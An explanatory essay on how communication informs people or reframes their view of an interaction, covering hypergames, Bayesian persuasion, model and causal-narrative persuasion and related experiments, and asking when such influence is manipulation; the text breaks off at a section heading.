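# How communication changes the way people understand an interaction, and when this is manipulation

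## How does changing someone's view of an interaction differ from informing them?

People in an interaction rely on their understanding of the situation: who takes part, what each person can do, and what each stands to gain or lose. Communication can give them new facts, or it can change how they see the situation so that the same facts lead to a different choice. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people do, can describe both. Economists have studied in great detail how people inform one another. A smaller literature, which developed in operational research from the late 1970s, studies people who share a situation but see it as different games. Philosophers ask which of these influences are manipulative.

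Here, the sender is the party who communicates, and the receiver is the party whose beliefs, understanding of the situation, or choice may change.

### A game and its payoffs

In game theory, a game is a description of an interaction. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) lists its elements as players, actions, payoffs and information. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about, including money, guilt, loyalty and concern for the other person. For example, someone who would hate to have cheated a friend already has a lower payoff for cheating.

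Suppose Anna and Ben have agreed to share the work on a project. Each must decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to do their part (cooperate) or leave it to the other (defect). Anna's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Anna defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If Ben cooperates, Anna gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for her in both cases, and Ben is in the same position, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each. Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. *Hypergame Theory* (Kovach, Gibson and Lamont, 2015) uses the same structure for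 an arms race in which two nations both arm, though each ranks mutual disarmament higher.

Suppose Anna thinks Ben will cooperate with probability p. Her expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is 3p if she cooperates and 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, if she defects. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + p, for any p. A mutual friend who brings Anna perfectly reliable news of Ben's intentions will change what she believes, but as long as she sees the interaction as this game, nothing she could learn about Ben's move will make her cooperate.

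### Informing: the prosecutor and the judge

In most situations, information does affect choices. The standard account starts from a prior belief, the probability a person gives to a possibility before seeing some evidence. Updating means revising that probability in light of the evidence. Bayes's rule gives the correct revised probability, which is the share of all the cases where this evidence would appear in which the possibility is true.

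*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge to examine how far a sender can sway a receiver who updates beliefs without error. The defendant is either guilty or innocent, and both officials assign a prior probability of 0.3 to his guilt. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, regardless of the truth. He chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

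With no investigation the judge acquits everybody, since guilt is less likely than innocence. With an investigation that always reveals the truth she convicts 30 percent of defendants. The prosecutor can do better than either. His best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven of the innocent ones. For 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty, the results look like this:

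| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's belief in guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | Convict |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 0 | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that 70 percent are innocent, yet she makes no mistake in her reasoning. When the result points to guilt, half of such defendants are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. If the prosecutor implicated any more innocent people, her belief in guilt would fall below 0.5 and he would lose every conviction. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. Without that assumption, he would have to implicate slightly fewer innocent people.

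Bayes's rule does constrain the prosecutor, because the judge's beliefs after the evidence must average out to her prior. Here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint, so the best investigation can be found by graphing the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief in guilt. The payoff is 0 until the belief reaches 0.5, where it jumps to 1. An investigation with two possible results splits the prior into two later beliefs with the same average. Its expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the points on the graph for those two beliefs. The best line runs from belief 0, payoff 0, to belief 0.5, payoff 1. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6, which is the conviction rate.

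The judge gains nothing from the investigation. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right about the 70 innocent defendants. After the investigation, she is right about 30 guilty defendants and 40 innocent ones, which is also 70. She isn't worse off on average either, which is generally true of receivers who update correctly on evidence whose origin they understand.

The 60 percent conviction rate depends on how the judge weighs her errors. Matthew Robertson, who studied the same example with a loss-averse judge, points out that the original treats convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty as equally bad. A judge who required a 0.9 probability of guilt would convict at most 33 percent of defendants (0.3 divided by 0.9), barely more than the 30 percent convicted under full disclosure. Robertson finds that the prosecutor still benefits when the judge is extremely loss-averse,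 provided the prosecutor does not underestimate her aversion.

In this example, the investigation changes only the probabilities the judge assigns to guilt and innocence. She still chooses between convicting and acquitting, the defendant is still either guilty or innocent, and her payoffs stay the same because Kamenica and Gentzkow explicitly bar the sender from affecting them. Later variations have tended to relax other parts of the set-up. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), for instance, the prosecutor does not know the prior and has only the court's conviction rate of 40 percent to go on, but the defendant is still either innocent or guilty and the judge still considers both errors equally bad.

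Informing someone truthfully can still harm them. *Strategies of Persuasion, Manipulation and Propaganda* (Franke and van Rooij, 2015) gives an example with six equally likely states. A receiver chooses between a safe action, which yields 2 in every state, and a risky one, which yields −1, 1, 3, 7, −1 and 1. The risky action averages 5/3, so she chooses the safe one. Then someone truthfully tells her that the last two states are not the case. The risky action now averages 5/2, so she switches. If the first state is the real one, the true statement has left her 3 worse off. Franke and van Rooij add that an ideally rational receiver who knew that the sender wanted her to take the risk would not fall for such a selective truth. They conclude that successful manipulation, a word they use broadly for any purposeful influence, has to exploit some weakness, such as a limited awareness of what the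 decision involves.

### Subjective games and hypergames

The prosecutor could also try to change how the judge sees parts of the game that Kamenica and Gentzkow hold constant. He could mention a lesser charge that she had not considered. He could tell her that an acquittal will end her career, or that the town looks to her as its last protection.

Such remarks change a participant's subjective game, which is the game as that participant represents it. A subjective game may differ from the real game and from other people's subjective games. Reframing means changing someone's subjective game through communication, whether fairly or unfairly.

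P. G. Bennett built hypergame theory on this idea in 1977. *Aristotle's fallacy* (Giesen and Bennett, 1979) describes it as a generalisation of the conventional game model and applies it to a case from the oil shipping business. In its simplest form, a hypergame is a collection of games, one per player. Each player's game contains the players she thinks are taking part, the actions she thinks each of them has, and the payoffs she thinks each of them attaches to the outcomes. She also assumes that everyone else sees the same game she does (Sasaki and Kijima, 2012, *Hypergames and Bayesian Games*), while only an outside analyst sees the whole collection.

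*Modeling Systems of Holding Back as Hypergames* (Sasaki, Hämäläinen and Saarinen, 2015) applies this to a long-married Finnish couple. Both would like more romance, but each believes the other has lost interest. Every evening, each spouse chooses to be romantic or to carry on as usual. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the husband's ranking first.

| Husband's choice, wife's choice | As the husband sees it | As the wife sees it | With both sets of wishes known |
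|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic, romantic | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Romantic, as usual | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| As usual, romantic | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| As usual, as usual | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the husband's version, his wife prefers an ordinary evening whatever he does. His best reply is an ordinary evening too, since he would rather not make a romantic gesture that she doesn't return. The wife reasons the same way about him. So they have an ordinary evening, which is the second-worst outcome for both. In the last column, where each knows what the other wants, a romantic evening is also a Nash equilibrium, and it is the best outcome for both.

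Neither learns anything from these evenings, because each expected the other to do nothing and was right. Sasaki and colleagues think this is why such a couple can stay stuck for years. If the husband came home with roses anyway, his wife would see him do something that made no sense in her version of the game, and she might start to revise it. Saying "I miss the way we used to be" could have the same effect.

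The couple do not suspect that they see different games. Trencsenyi and colleagues reserve the term second-level hypergame for situations in which at least one player realises that others may see things differently. A sender who sets out to reframe an interaction for someone normally realises this, which already gives the sender an advantage over a receiver who assumes there is only one way to see it.

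### Is reframing just more information?

One could object that "I miss the way we used to be" is a plain report of a fact, so the husband has been informed and there is no need for a second concept. A result by Sasaki and Kijima gives this objection formal support. They show how to rewrite any hypergame as a Bayesian game, the standard model of players who are unsure about one another. If a player overlooks somebody, they add that person to her game with a single action, "non-participation". If she overlooks an action, they add it with a very low payoff. The players' games then differ only in their payoffs, and beliefs about payoffs can be expressed as probabilities.

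The rewriting works, but the husband in the rewritten game gives probability 1 to a wife who has lost interest and probability 0 to the wife he actually has. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by a measure of how well the evidence fits each possibility, so a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. To change his view, he needs a new prior or a new list of possibilities, which Bayes's rule does not provide. The difficulty is greater in cases of unawareness, where a person does not have the possibility in mind at all, as opposed to thinking it unlikely.

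So the same sentence can inform one listener and reframe the interaction for another. A husband who had thought it 10 percent likely that his wife still cared would treat her sentence as evidence and update his estimate. If the thought had never occurred to him, he would come to see the interaction as a different game. People probably rarely assign a possibility a probability of exactly zero, and there must be many intermediate cases in which people were technically aware of a possibility but it played no part in their thinking.

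The distinction still matters in practice, because reframing changes which information is relevant. Sasaki and Kijima mention two players, one of whom sees a prisoner's dilemma while the other sees the game of chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. If someone makes Anna realise that the client will sue when neither partner does the work, her payoff for mutual defection drops from 1 to −1 and her game becomes chicken. Her expected payoff is now 5p − (1 − p), or 6p − 1, from defecting and 3p from cooperating, so cooperating is better whenever p is below one third. Information about Ben's plans was useless to her before, but now it determines what she should do.

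Hypergame theory is less helpful when a message changes what people want for themselves. In Sasaki and Kijima's definitions, a player misperceives the game when her idea of another player's actions or payoffs differs from that player's own idea of them. She cannot misperceive her own actions or payoffs. This suits the Finnish couple, who each know what they want but misjudge what the other wants. But if a message changes how much Anna cares about finishing the project, the theory gives one game before the message and another after it, and no grounds for calling either mistaken.

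Talk can also change the game itself. Andrew Colman, a psychologist who writes on game theory, observes that players in everyday interactions often deliberately alter the rules and payoffs while they are under way. Ben changes his actual payoffs if he signs a contract to pay Anna 3 if he defects. If he only persuades her that he would feel terrible about defecting, he has changed her view of the game but not the game, and she may be wrong about how he would feel.

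### What a message can change

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) remark in *Using Models to Persuade* that economists have mostly studied the disclosure of information. They study model persuasion, in which the sender proposes an interpretation of evidence that the receiver already has. In one of their examples, shown in the first row below, an estate agent says that house prices in a neighbourhood are high because of its schools. Unlike the judge in the courtroom, a receiver persuaded in this way can end up worse off on average.

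| What changes | Everyday message | How the receiver's picture differs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation of evidence | "Prices are high here because of the schools." | Known prices now count as a sign of good schools. |
| Options | "You don't have to decide today." | Waiting has joined yes and no. |
| Payoffs | "Your daughter will remember whether you came." | Staying at the office costs more than it did. |
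| Roles and beliefs about others | "He isn't attacking you, he's asking for help." | An opponent has become someone in need, and his next move looks different. |
| Self-image | "You've never been a person who walks away." | Leaving would now say something about who one is. |

Few real messages fit in only one row. Suppose Ben tells Anna before they choose, "We built this together, and I know neither of us will let it down." The sentence presents them as partners, raises p, Anna's estimate of the chance that Ben will do his part, and makes it more shameful for her to leave him with the work. If the shame lowers her payoff for defecting on a cooperator from 5 to 2, her expected payoff is 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from defecting and 3p from cooperating, so cooperating is better when p is above one half. Neither change would be enough alone. More trust in Ben would not have moved her in the original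 game, where defecting was better at every p, and shame would not move her if she still expected him to shirk.

Anna's view of the game changes in the same way whether Ben means what he says or plans to take the 5 and leave her with 0. Changing how someone sees a game is therefore not enough to count as manipulation. Philosophers usually understand manipulation as objectionable influence that is neither coercion nor the offering of reasons, though they disagree about the exact definition. The wife who tells her husband that she misses the old days changes his view of their game more thoroughly than Ben changes Anna's, and she does it by correcting a mistake.

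## How can a message change the way someone interprets evidence?

Politicians often reinterpret facts that their audience already has, like the estate agent who attributes high house prices to good schools. American presidential candidates who do badly in the Iowa caucuses, an early contest for the nomination, often tell donors that Iowa picks corn and New Hampshire picks presidents. The donors already know the Iowa result, and the candidate wants them to stop treating it as evidence of the candidate's chances.

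In their theory of model persuasion, Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that a receiver who hears several interpretations of the evidence adopts the one that makes the evidence most probable, given her prior beliefs. An interpretation, which they call a model, specifies how probable the known evidence would be in each possible state of the world. To calculate a model's fit, they average these probabilities, weighting each by how likely the receiver initially thought that state was. The receiver then applies Bayes's rule correctly using the model she has adopted, so any mistake she makes comes from her choice of model.

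### The founder's record

Suppose an investor is deciding whether to fund an entrepreneur's sixth startup. His first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. All his startups actually have the same probability of success, θ, and the investor assumes this unless someone suggests otherwise. Before seeing his record, she considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

For a given θ, the probability of two failures followed by three successes is (1 − θ)²θ³. She doesn't know θ, so the fit of the true model is the average over all its values:

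∫₀¹ (1 − θ)² θ³ dθ = 1/60, or about 1.7%

Her prediction for the sixth startup is the average of θ, with each value weighted by how probable it makes the record:

∫₀¹ θ · (1 − θ)² θ³ dθ ÷ 1/60 = 1/105 ÷ 1/60 = 4/7, or about 57%

The entrepreneur wants her money. He tells her that he became a different kind of founder after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. Under this model there are two unrelated probabilities of success, one for the first two startups and one for the rest, and its fit is the product of two averages:

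∫₀¹ (1 − θ)² dθ × ∫₀¹ θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or about 8.3%

Her prediction now depends only on the three successes. It is ∫₀¹ θ · θ³ dθ ÷ ∫₀¹ θ³ dθ = 1/5 ÷ 1/4, or 80%.

The false story makes the record five times as probable as the true one does, so she adopts it. A single θ cannot fit both halves of the record well, because a low value makes the successes improbable and a high value makes the failures improbable. Two values can fit the record better because each only has to match one half.

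He could have put the turning point elsewhere. The same calculation gives these results:

| Startups that count | Fit | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| All five (true) | 1.7% | 57% |
| The last four | 2.5% | 67% |
| The last three | 8.3% | 80% |
| The last two | 2.8% | 75% |
| Only the last | 1.7% | 67% |

Every false story fits the evidence at least as well as the truth does. This founder is lucky, because the best-fitting story also makes him look best. Senders usually have to accept a somewhat worse fit to look better, or the reverse.

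### Why a story that fits well moves beliefs less

Let p be the receiver's prior belief in some claim, q her belief after she adopts the sender's model, and f the model's fit, which is the probability of the evidence under that model. By Bayes's rule, q equals p times the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by f. That probability cannot exceed 1, so q is at most p/f, and therefore f is at most p/q. To double someone's belief in a claim, a sender needs a model under which the evidence has a probability of at most one half. For a tenfold increase, the limit is one tenth. The same reasoning applied to the claim's denial shows that f is also at most (1 − p)/(1 − q), which limits how far the sender can lower a belief.

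The algebra works this way because evidence that people should have expected anyway gives them little reason to change their minds. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example, a basketball player makes one free throw. Suppose a fan thought beforehand that the player had a one-in-a-million chance of being the next LeBron James. To raise that chance to one half, a sender needs a model in which the probability of making the free throw was at most two in a million. The fan knows that ordinary players make free throws all the time, so his own model fits far better and he keeps it.

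The investor is much more exposed to persuasion. Her own model has a fit of only 1/60, so a rival model can raise one of her prior beliefs up to sixtyfold. Before she saw the record, she gave a 1 percent probability to θ being above 0.99. If she were willing to consider any story, the founder could raise this to 60 percent, for example by claiming that the very best founders always fail exactly twice and then succeed three times. Most investors would reject this story. Schwartzstein and Sunderam take as given which stories a receiver is willing to consider, but much real persuasion probably depends on which stories those are.

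### Noisy records, rival senders and private messages

A messy record helps a persuader because every simple model fits it badly, including the true one. Suppose an investor with the same prior as before sees the results of ten startups instead of five. If all ten succeeded, the constant-θ model has a fit of 1/11. If five succeeded and five failed, its fit to the particular order of results is 1/2,772. A persuader could therefore raise a prior belief by a factor of up to 11 in the first case and up to 2,772 in the second. Schwartzstein and Sunderam think this is why financial markets, where prices move largely at random, give analysts who find patterns in charts so much room to persuade.

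For the same reason, more evidence doesn't necessarily protect the receiver. A longer record gives the founder more places to put a turning point. Extra evidence does help if much of it allows only one interpretation.

When senders compete, each needs a story that fits the evidence better than the others' stories, so they are all pushed towards stories in which the evidence was bound to turn out as it did. In the extreme case f is 1, and by the two limits above q must equal p. The receiver is back at her prior, as if she had never seen the evidence. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that this may be why public opinion seems to change so little, although a single persuader can change people's beliefs a lot. Even a sender who only wants the receiver to end up with the correct belief can do better with an untrue story that leads to that belief and fits the evidence too well, because a rival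 can beat the true model with a story that fits better.

A sender can be more persuasive by speaking to receivers privately. An estate agent can tell a young family that prices are high because of the schools, and a retired couple that it is because the streets are quiet. At a joint viewing, everybody hears both explanations, and the couple may find the one about schools more convincing. Schwartzstein and Sunderam construct cases in which a sender can get two people to invest by privately giving each a different story, but cannot do so with any public message or list of messages. Speaking publicly reduces the sender's influence most when the listeners have very different prior beliefs or start from different interpretations.

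### What these receivers fail to consider

The receivers in this theory are naive in several ways. They never think of a new interpretation themselves, and they have no opinion about which interpretations are likely before they see how well each one fits the evidence. They do not discount a story even when the person telling it has something to gain, and they overlook that the sender chose it after seeing the evidence.

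Each of these affects the result in the startup example. Suppose the investor had initially thought there was a 10 percent chance that the founder changed after his second startup. His record would raise this to 36 percent (0.1 × 1/12 against 0.9 × 1/60), and she would give the sixth startup about a 65 percent chance of success instead of 80. If she also remembered that he could have claimed a turning point in any of four places, and divided the 10 percent equally among them, the probability that he changed before the last three startups would be only 11 percent.

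Schwartzstein and Sunderam relax some of these assumptions and report that their main results broadly hold. They let receivers apply a stricter test to senders with a conflict of interest, and they also let receivers average over several models instead of picking one. An investor who required an interested party's story to fit ten times as well as her own would turn this founder down, since his fits only five times as well. With a longer and messier record, he might well pass her test. New evidence does not always help her either, because he can offer a new story in response.

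The assumption that receivers cannot invent stories is more plausible than it may sound. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare receivers to a comedian's audience, who can tell whether a joke is funny but could not have written it. Checking a story about the founder takes one calculation of fit, while finding the best story means searching through the alternatives. There are 16 ways to divide five startups into consecutive periods and more than 500,000 ways to divide twenty. These numbers don't prove that the search is hard, since a computer can take shortcuts in a problem this simple, but people have to do it in their heads. *On the Complexity of Forming Mental Models* (Kendall and Oprea, 2024) finds that forming models is mentally demanding.

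### Stories told before the evidence arrives

A natural safeguard would be to make senders commit to an interpretation in advance. Chiara Aina studies such senders in *Tailored Stories* (2025). The safeguard is weak if a sender may offer more than one story, as the judge from the courtroom example can illustrate. She starts with a belief in guilt of 0.3 and convicts at 0.5. Suppose she is about to learn whether the suspect fled on the night of the crime or stayed at home, and the prosecutor gives her two interpretations beforehand:

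- Guilty people always run, and innocent people run three times in seven.
- Guilty people always stay put to look innocent, and innocent people stay put three times in seven.

If the suspect fled, the first story has a fit of 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 and the second a fit of 0.4. The judge adopts the first, and her belief in guilt becomes 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, so she convicts. If he stayed at home, the numbers are reversed and she adopts the second story, so she convicts every suspect as long as she has no view of her own that fits better. In Bayesian persuasion the prosecutor could get convictions in no more than 60 percent of cases, because the judge's later beliefs had to average out to 0.3, whereas here they average 0.5. She could protect herself by noticing that the two stories contradict each other, but she can adopt whichever fits best without checking whether they are consistent.

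### Advisers and investors

In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) tested the theory with online participants who played either financial advisers or investors. Each pair saw whether an imaginary company had succeeded or failed in each of the last ten years. Both knew that the company had changed its chief executive once during that time, and that its probability of success could change only then. The adviser sent the investor a message giving a year for the change and a probability of success before and after it. The investor then estimated the probability under the current chief executive, and earned more for accuracy. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high, some if it was low, and some if it was accurate. Investors knew that the three types of adviser were equally common, but not which type they had.

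Only the last part of the message, the probability of success after the change, affects the investor's pay. The other two parts, the year of the change and the probability before it, help make that figure believable. In one of Barron and Fries's illustrations, the chief executive actually changed after year 6, and the probability of success fell from 66 to 50 percent. An adviser who wants a high estimate moves the change to year 3 and claims that the probability rose from 33 to 72 percent. This credits the new chief executive with some of the old one's good years, and the lower figure for the early period keeps the account consistent with the record.

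In one version, with 180 advisers and 180 investors, the advisers knew the true numbers. In another, with the same number of new participants, the advisers knew only the public record, and the investors knew this. In both versions, investors' estimates moved in the direction the adviser wanted. The second result is more informative because, under the standard theory of strategic communication, a message from someone who knows nothing extra should have no effect. But the investors' response may have been reasonable, since working out a probability from ten years of results is difficult and they might have hoped that the adviser was better at it.

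Barron and Fries then tested the effect of fit directly. Investors received one message from a human adviser and one from a computer, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they thought more accurate about the present. The computer always gave the true current probability, but its account of the past fitted the record either very well or rather badly. When it fitted well, investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's message. The computer was equally accurate about the present in both cases, so this is good evidence that fit persuades people. But participants knew that the computer advisers differed in skill, so they could reasonably have taken a poor fit as a sign of an unskilled adviser.

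The effect is also much weaker than the theory's all-or-nothing rule predicts. Barron and Fries estimate that raising a message's fit by a tenth of the best possible fit makes investors only about 3 percentage points more likely to adopt it. In a round where the computer's message was the complete truth, investors still chose the human's message 49 percent of the time. Some of the human advisers were paid for accuracy, so this figure overstates how often investors chose a lie over the truth.

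Advisers seemed to choose their messages strategically. Those who wanted a high estimate exaggerated the current probability and understated the earlier one, while those who wanted a low estimate did the reverse. When they could see that the competing message fitted the record well, they made their own fit better and exaggerated less. This is consistent with the trade-off between fit and movement, but not with the extreme case in which competition cancels the effect of the evidence entirely.

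In another comparison, some investors saw the adviser's full story and others saw only the claim about the present. On average, the full story was no more persuasive. Compared with the claim alone, explanations that fitted the record well brought investors closer to the adviser's claim, and explanations that fitted badly left them further from it.

Barron and Fries also tried three ways of protecting investors, each with 90 advisers and 90 investors. The table compares them with the original version in which advisers knew the truth. In that version, investors whose adviser had a conflict of interest misjudged the true probability by an average of 15.3 percentage points.

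| Protective measure | Change in average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Investors learn what their adviser is paid for | −0.7 |
| Investors write down their own interpretation first | +0.5 |
| Advisers cannot see the company's record | −0.1 |

None of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. Disclosure did make investors trust advisers with a conflict of interest less, which made investors more accurate when such an adviser lied. But about 30 percent of these advisers' messages were true, and investors who distrusted those may have lost some of the accuracy they had gained. The estimates are consistent with this loss, but it is not statistically significant.

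The second measure's failure is more surprising, since a receiver who already has an interpretation that fits the evidence well should be harder to persuade. But the advisers in all three tests knew more than the investors, so investors had a good reason to listen to them even after forming their own view. *Narrative Persuasion 3* (Barron and Fries, 2025) is a follow-up, registered in February 2025, to test disclosure and prior estimates with advisers who know no more than the investors.

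### Stories about what causes what

Many interpretations are claims about causes. *A Model of Competing Narratives*, by Eliaz and Spiegler, represents these narratives as diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. Each diagram links an action to an outcome through other variables, and people who believe it use it to predict what the action will achieve. The paper assumes that public opinion favours hopeful narratives, which promise the best results if people act on them, over those that best fit the evidence.

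Charles and Kendall (2025), in *Causal Narratives*, give the example of a parent who hears that social media use causes depression in teenagers. This story, ban → social media use → depression, makes a ban look useful. If depression instead leads teenagers to use social media, the true diagram is ban → social media use ← depression, and a ban would do nothing for depression. The parent sees the same correlation between social media use and depression in either case.

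For their experiments, Charles and Kendall removed everything that participants might have opinions about. People chose between blue and green, and they wanted an outcome to be "on". They could study a table of past cases that also contained a symbol. In the main dataset, these four combinations were equally common:

| Choice | Symbol | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Triangle | On |
| Blue | Hash | Off |
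| Green | Hash | On |
| Green | Hash | Off |

Counting the rows shows that the outcome is on half the time with either colour. The symbol has no influence on anything. Participants then received advice. One version gave two true observations, that the triangle appears only with blue and that the outcome is always on when there is a triangle, as reasons to choose blue more often. Charles and Kendall call this a chain narrative because it suggests that the choice affects the symbol and the symbol affects the outcome.

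Someone who believes in the chain calculates the chance that the outcome is on as follows. Blue produces a triangle half the time, and then the outcome is always on. The other half of the time blue produces a hash, and the outcome is on in one third of all cases with a hash. That gives 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3 for blue, and the same method gives 1/3 for green. The mistake is using the one-third rate for hashes, which mixes blue and green rows, even though the outcome is never on when blue produces a hash.

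The opposite advice, based on the same table, was to choose green to be safe, because blue always leads to off when the symbol is a hash. This is a collider narrative, in which the choice and the symbol each affect the outcome separately. Someone who believes it thinks triangles turn up a quarter of the time whatever she chooses, so she expects blue to succeed only a quarter of the time and green to succeed at least 3/8 of the time.

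Participants chose what percentage of the time they wanted blue. They earned a dollar if the outcome was on, minus a cost that grew as their choice moved away from 50 percent, so 50 percent was the best choice. Average choices under the two kinds of advice differed by 18 percentage points among 1,527 online participants, and the results were similar for 103 students in a laboratory at the London School of Economics. The shifts went in the directions the diagrams predict but were smaller than predicted. Participants who fully believed the chain would have chosen blue 75 percent of the time.

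Some people follow any advice they receive. To find out how many, Charles and Kendall gave the chain advice again with a dataset in which the pattern did not exist. Average choices were significantly lower there than in the main dataset, by 0.07. They then excluded the 47 percent of the online sample who had moved towards the baseless advice, and the remaining participants still responded to the two narratives in the main dataset much as before. The chain advice influenced choices even in a dataset where blue made success less likely and following the advice cost people money.

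Participants also had their own causal stories before they received any advice. Only a quarter started near the correct choice of one half, and about 50 percent already leaned towards blue. In a separate treatment, Charles and Kendall asked 201 people to write advice for others who would see the same data. For the main dataset, 37 percent gave the correct advice, 14.5 percent wrote a chain narrative and 2 percent wrote a collider narrative. Those who wrote chain narratives mostly followed their own advice, and participants who received it also chose blue more often. The writers had no reason to mislead anyone. These results count against Schwartzstein and Sunderam's assumption that receivers depend on experts for their stories.

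Charles and Kendall's results also count against the idea that people adopt one story and drop the rest. Participants who saw the chain and collider advice together made choices in between. When asked how likely each causal story was, they gave some weight to both in 92 percent of answers. Eliaz and Spiegler's rule would have predicted that people clearly favor the chain, which promises more. Two hundred Democrats and Republicans also judged pairs of stories on ten familiar topics. In one pair, arming citizens either puts guns into criminals' hands or protects people against criminals who already have them. Participants gave some weight to both stories in 94 percent of cases.

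### Why it is hard to correct a causal story

Charles and Kendall also tested a correction. They showed participants a small table of how often each colour led to each outcome, with a recommendation to choose one half. When participants saw this beside the chain advice, their average choice fell between the two recommendations. The correction reduced the false story's effect but did not eliminate it, even though participants had the complete data.

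*Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) gives one reason why corrections may be difficult even when the receiver reasons more carefully. In the paper's model, the sender cannot falsify data but chooses which variables to mention. A naive receiver accepts any causal story consistent with the data, so she believes that one thing causes another whenever the two are correlated. A sophisticated receiver accepts a story only if the data rule out every alternative she can construct from the variables she knows about.

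One example is an employee who is considering an MBA. People with MBAs earn more, but suppose this is only because ability and social skills lead both to degrees and to high earnings. The employee suspects that high earnings may lead people to get MBAs. The business school then tells her about work experience, which raises earnings and is unrelated to having an MBA. If high earnings led people to get MBAs, experienced people would be more likely to have one, but they aren't. Yet among people with the same earnings, experience and degrees are related, as one would expect if both raised earnings. The employee concludes that an MBA raises earnings. She reasons correctly about the three variables she knows but wrongly assumes that there are no others.

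Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that a sender cannot convince a sophisticated receiver that a causal link runs opposite to its true direction, whichever variables the sender selects. But the sender can pass off a correlation produced by a hidden common cause as a causal link, often with no more than one or two well-chosen variables.

The employer, who would have to pay for the degree, has a harder time convincing the employee that an MBA doesn't raise earnings. If he suggests that ability explains the link between MBAs and earnings, she can check that ability is related to both. But among people of equal ability, those with MBAs still earn more because of their social skills, so she still thinks the degree raises earnings. He has to name every common cause before the link disappears from the data, and in a real labour market he may not know them all.

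## How can a message add options or rule them out?

The business school persuades the employee by naming a factor she had not thought of. A message can also name an action the listener had not thought of, or rule out an outcome, as "they will never sue" does for a listener who was worried about a lawsuit. It can do any of these things without changing what the listener wants.

### A contract nobody had thought of

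In their original game, Anna and Ben both defected and got 1 each, whatever they knew about each other's plans. Suppose a friend now tells them both about a standard contract that was available all along but that neither had thought of. If both sign, both must cooperate. If only one signs, the contract has no force and the signer defects.

| | Ben signs | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|---|
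| **Anna signs** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Anna cooperates** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Anna defects** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben signs, Anna gets 3 by signing and 1 by defecting. If he does anything else, signing and defecting give her the same payoff. Signing therefore weakly dominates defecting, which means it is never worse and sometimes better. Ben is in the same position, so both have good reason to sign, and they get 3 each instead of 1.

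The payoffs in the four original cells are the same as before, and neither player has become kinder or more trusting. Mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium, because if Ben is certain to defect, Anna gets 1 whether she signs or not. But if she thinks he will sign with probability s, signing raises her expected payoff by 2s, so even a slight chance that he will sign is enough reason for her to sign.

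The friend has to tell both of them. If only Anna knew about the contract, her signature would achieve nothing until she told Ben. Normally she would want to tell him, but suppose she expects him to cooperate anyway, perhaps because he has not thought the matter through. Then she expects to get 5 by keeping quiet and defecting, but only 3 if she tells him and they both sign. The friend also has to be right that the contract is binding. If no court would enforce it and only Anna keeps to it, she gets 0 and Ben gets 5.

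### Unaware of a possibility, or sure that it is false?

*Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) shows with an example that being unaware of something can lead to different behaviour than giving it a probability of zero.

A decision maker must choose between two policies. The first is right in the ordinary state of the world and the second in an unusual state. Only an expert can see which state has occurred, and he can send her only a 0 (ordinary) or a 1 (unusual). They have the same interests, since each loses 1 if she chooses the wrong policy. The expert also loses 10 if he sends the wrong signal, so it is in his interest to be honest. The decision maker expects a 0 but receives a 1.

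If she had considered the unusual state but given it probability zero, she now has to form new beliefs, because Bayes's rule can't be used to update on an event she thought impossible. Only the unusual state can explain the expert's behaviour, so she concludes that it has occurred and switches to the second policy. If she was unaware of the unusual state, she can't explain his behaviour this way. She concludes that he has acted irrationally and against his own interest, and keeps to the first policy.

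She might also think of a new explanation that is wrong. In another version of the example, the surprising signal makes her imagine a state in which the expert's interests oppose hers, so she ignores his advice. A sender who wants to make someone aware of a possibility therefore usually has to describe it. A hint may be enough for a person who has dismissed the possibility, but someone who never had it in mind can come up with a different explanation.

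### How games with unawareness are built

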